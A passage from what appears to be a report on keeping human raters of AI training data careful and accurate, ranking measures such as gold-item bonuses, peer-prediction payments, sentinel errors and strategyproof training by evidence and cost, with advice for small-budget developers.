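| 2 | Bonus for accuracy on gold items | Payment for correct answers reduced partisan answers in surveys | About 24 cents an item in the example, and far more with a good AI tool |
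| 3 | Paid questions about how peers will answer | Helped in one experiment, no detectable effect in another | An extra question on each item, plus bonuses |
| 4 | Explaining the purpose | Tested on paid workers, with at most a slight gain in accuracy | Almost nothing |
| 5 | One named rater for each topic | Indirect, from people dividing money | One person's habits can dominate the topic |
| 6 | Showing raters their effect | Indirect, from volunteers who rated more films | Retraining models to measure the effect |
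| 7 | Sentinels | Simulations only | Control of the AI tool, and a supply of convincing errors |
| 8 | Payment for agreement on rankings | Simulations and existing data | At least two raters per item, and a reward for shared shortcuts |
| 9 | Fewer raters for longer | No direct test | Fatigue and a narrower range of views |
| 10 | Strategyproof training | Mathematical proofs | Possibly a much worse model |

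A developer with a small budget could start by explaining the purpose and giving regular feedback on gold items, with the longer response wrong on half of them. Lowering the cost of care would also help, for example by paying for the time it takes to check a legal claim. Halving that cost from 10 cents to 5 halves the bonus in every row of the payment table.

The top two measures work the same way in a small team as in a huge workforce, so a developer can use them without knowing whether dilution makes raters less careful. Putting one person in charge of each topic is riskier. It would rank higher if an experiment like the one in the previous section found that sole trainers were more accurate than pairs.
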